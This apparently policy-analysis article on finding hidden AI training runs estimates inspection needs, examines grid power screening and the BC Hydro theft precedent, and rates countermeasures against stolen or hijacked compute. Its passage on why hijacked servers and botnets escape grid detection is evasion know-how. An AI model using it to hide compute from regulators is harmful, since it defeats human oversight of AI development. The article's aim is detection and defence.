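A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 sites in the main scenario. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to visit about 2.3% of the 235,000 premises over two years, or fewer than 3,000 a year. America's workplace-safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

| Hidden run | Sites of 16 H100s | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed | Visits a year if inspectors don't know the size of the sites |
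|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and inspectors have to discover only one. Finding runs near the EU's threshold could require more inspections than OSHA makes, even if inspectors recognised every training site they visited.

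The results also depend heavily on the assumption about grid data. When Parshall tested the simplest possible screen, a lasting rise in monthly consumption, it missed 17% to 26% of the sites counted as caught in the main calculation. Inspectors would then have about twice as many premises to cover. If half their visits also failed, they would need about 10,000 visits a year for the run of 10^26 FLOP and more than 90,000 for the run of 10^25.

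Better data might reduce these numbers. Parshall added the recorded power use of real training jobs to recordings from two research campuses. At a building's own meter, software could often recognise the rhythm of training, but further up the grid the result depended heavily on the type of job and the electrical connection. Most American commercial meters record consumption only every 15 minutes or hour, too infrequently for this test. False alarms are an even bigger obstacle. If each of the country's 200,000 local distribution lines produced one a day, the authorities would have about six million a month to investigate.

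The inspection numbers are therefore best taken as a rough indication that searching for large runs is manageable. They leave out sites that generate their own electricity, and they have not been tested in a real inspection programme. Parshall also says that AI wrote the appendices, which contain the harder scenarios and most of the detail on past cases.

### The British Columbia precedent

Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates from police records that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to 16 H100s, and that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak. The utility BC Hydro installed smart meters and compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount customers' meters recorded. It eventually had about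 9,000 measuring points and reported that theft had fallen by more than 80%.

The precedent is weaker than it seems. Theft had been declining since 2012, but BC Hydro introduced the comparison across its distribution lines only around 2015, so smart meters and earlier analysis must account for much of the fall. The number of sites is also uncertain because it is based only on the electricity used for lighting. Including ventilation and cooling would reduce it to between 1,200 and 1,700 larger sites.

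Comparing supply with metered use reveals only electricity that nobody is paying for. A hidden training site that paid its bills would add equally to both figures, so the comparison would miss it. The authorities would have to notice its unusual consumption instead, as Sacramento's utility did when it gave police lists of customers with high electricity use. The threshold for those lists eventually fell to an average of about 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of the 16-chip site's load.

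### Why a hijack does not stand out on the grid

Grid searches look for undeclared loads, and a stolen chip creates one when a thief installs it somewhere new. Parshall's calculations apply to stolen chips too, because 16 stolen H100s draw as much power as 16 bought ones. A hijacked server, however, stays where its owner installed it and uses electricity the owner already expects to pay for.

By Parshall's figures, the eight accelerators in Utrecht would draw about 13 kilowatts at full load, including cooling. The university's ordinary consumption includes this electricity, along with the power for its laboratories, lecture halls and other computers. An intruder who used the server at night would increase the total, but so would a research group running its own work overnight. The utility would have no reason to treat the university as an undeclared data centre.

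A hijacked home computer is even less noticeable. A graphics card that draws 300 watts for seven hours a day adds an average of about 90 watts, or 7% of an American household's consumption. A botnet of 100,000 such computers would draw almost 9 megawatts, but each household's meter would record only a small increase.

In 2021, the communications authority in China's Jiangsu province found 4,502 internet addresses that were mining cryptocurrency. About 21% of them belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose machines intruders had hijacked. According to Parshall, the authority identified the addresses from their traffic to mining pools, not from electricity data. A training operation, by contrast, might not connect to any address that investigators recognised.

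### Which countermeasures still work against theft?

Rahman's simulations suggest that many small unregistered sites could together exceed existing compute thresholds, at extra cost. Rahman also rates measures that governments could take against such networks. The ratings do not cover stolen capacity, but the last column of the table below applies the same measures to it.

| Measure | Rating against non-state groups | Rating against states | Burden on others | Likely value against theft |
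|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Good for stolen chips, poor for hijacks and stolen accounts |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low | Good for insider misuse, less for remote intruders |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Small and indirect |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Good for stolen chips; for hijacks, only if inspectors examine the jobs |
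| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | Possibly useful after investigators find one victim |

Rahman rates registries highly because a scattered network needs more hardware than a single cluster, so its operators have to obtain many chips without appearing in the records. But an intruder can use chips already registered to someone else. Financial investigations have the same weakness. Rahman expects the authorities to notice a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware, but hijacking involves no such purchase.

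Whistleblower programmes are promising against networks of bought hardware because many people must help to buy the equipment, install it at each site and repair it. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one technician visit a year, so 130 sites would require at least one or two people working full time on repairs. Electricians and internet providers might also notice something odd.

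Remote intruders need far fewer helpers, since the victims' staff maintain the machines without knowing about the extra job. A reward might still persuade a member of the group to come forward. Rewards would be more useful against chip thieves, who need people to transport and sell the chips, and against insider misuse, which colleagues may be able to see. Rahman notes that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, and recommends a similar reward programme for tips about unauthorised training runs. If the programme covered misuse of an employer's hardware, a colleague who noticed a cluster administrator's private job would have somewhere to report it.

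The proposed memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about 50% for a developer trying to stay unregistered, and would require roughly five times as many sites. The extra cost would not deter a thief, who does not pay for the hardware, but needing more machines would mean more break-ins, each of which someone might notice.

Inspections have a long history in arms control. The United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Rahman thinks inspections would be particularly useful against scattered training because evidence from one site could expose the others. The disks and network records of a hijacked server might likewise lead investigators to the intruder's other victims. But inspectors would have to check the jobs on the machine as well as its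 serial numbers, and the owner would have to tell them which jobs were legitimate.

Traffic monitoring is the measure that theft might make more useful. Rahman rates it very low because most internet traffic is encrypted and a training site could need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home. Neither the content nor the amount of traffic would clearly identify training. But if one victim discovered an intrusion and investigators learned which server was coordinating the work, network operators could help find the remaining victims by looking for other machines in contact with that server, much as the Jiangsu authority looked for connections to mining pools.

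### What owners can see

Unlike an outside monitor, the owner of a machine knows which jobs are supposed to be running on it. Even simple measurements are therefore useful, because owners can look for work that nobody on their staff requested without having to recognise it as AI training.

Spending is the easiest thing for cloud customers to measure. Suppose a start-up rents eight H100s at $3 an hour each, or $576 a day. A thief who starts another thousand on its account adds $3,000 an hour, which exceeds the start-up's normal daily spending in about 12 minutes. That increase would be large enough for a spending alert to detect, although billing figures often arrive hours late. The start-up can limit the damage by asking its provider to cap the number of accelerators the account can use. It can also request an alert when someone starts a type of hardware or opens a service that the company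 has never used. Such an alert would have helped some of Mandiant's clients.

These alerts work best when the theft is large compared with the customer's normal use. A company that rents thousands of accelerators and whose needs change every week may not notice another eight. To spot them, it would have to break down its bill by team or project so that someone who knows the work can check each part.

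An owner of physical servers doesn't get an hourly bill, but can compare the list of approved jobs with power readings taken outside the server. Rahman and Tajdari checked one desktop computer's power figures against an ordinary smart plug, and a data-centre owner could do the same with a meter on each rack. The Utrecht server would draw about 8 kilowatts at full load, before cooling. If the meter showed that much at three in the morning and nobody had booked the machine, the department would have good reason to investigate, whatever the server's dashboard showed.

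This check would have revealed a case like ShadowRay without the sophisticated analysis used in the power studies. It is less informative on a server that researchers keep busy day and night, where an intruder's job would have to displace or slow down someone else's. The first sign might then be a complaint from a researcher whose experiment was taking twice as long as usual.

Endpoint security software, which checks a computer for malicious programs and suspicious behaviour, can help at an earlier stage. It may detect an unusual login, known malware or an unexpected system change, whatever the intruder plans to compute. This is the most realistic protection for home computers, whose owners have no job list and no administrator. On a research server, it is better at detecting the break-in than the training, because the same training software is installed there for legitimate use. There seems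 to be no published test of how often such products detect a hijacked machine that is training a model.

Someone outside the administrator's team, such as a finance officer or the head of the research group, could check for insider misuse by comparing the meter readings with the approved projects once a month. They would only need to ask what the accelerators were used for during hours not claimed for any project, which doesn't require understanding the training code.
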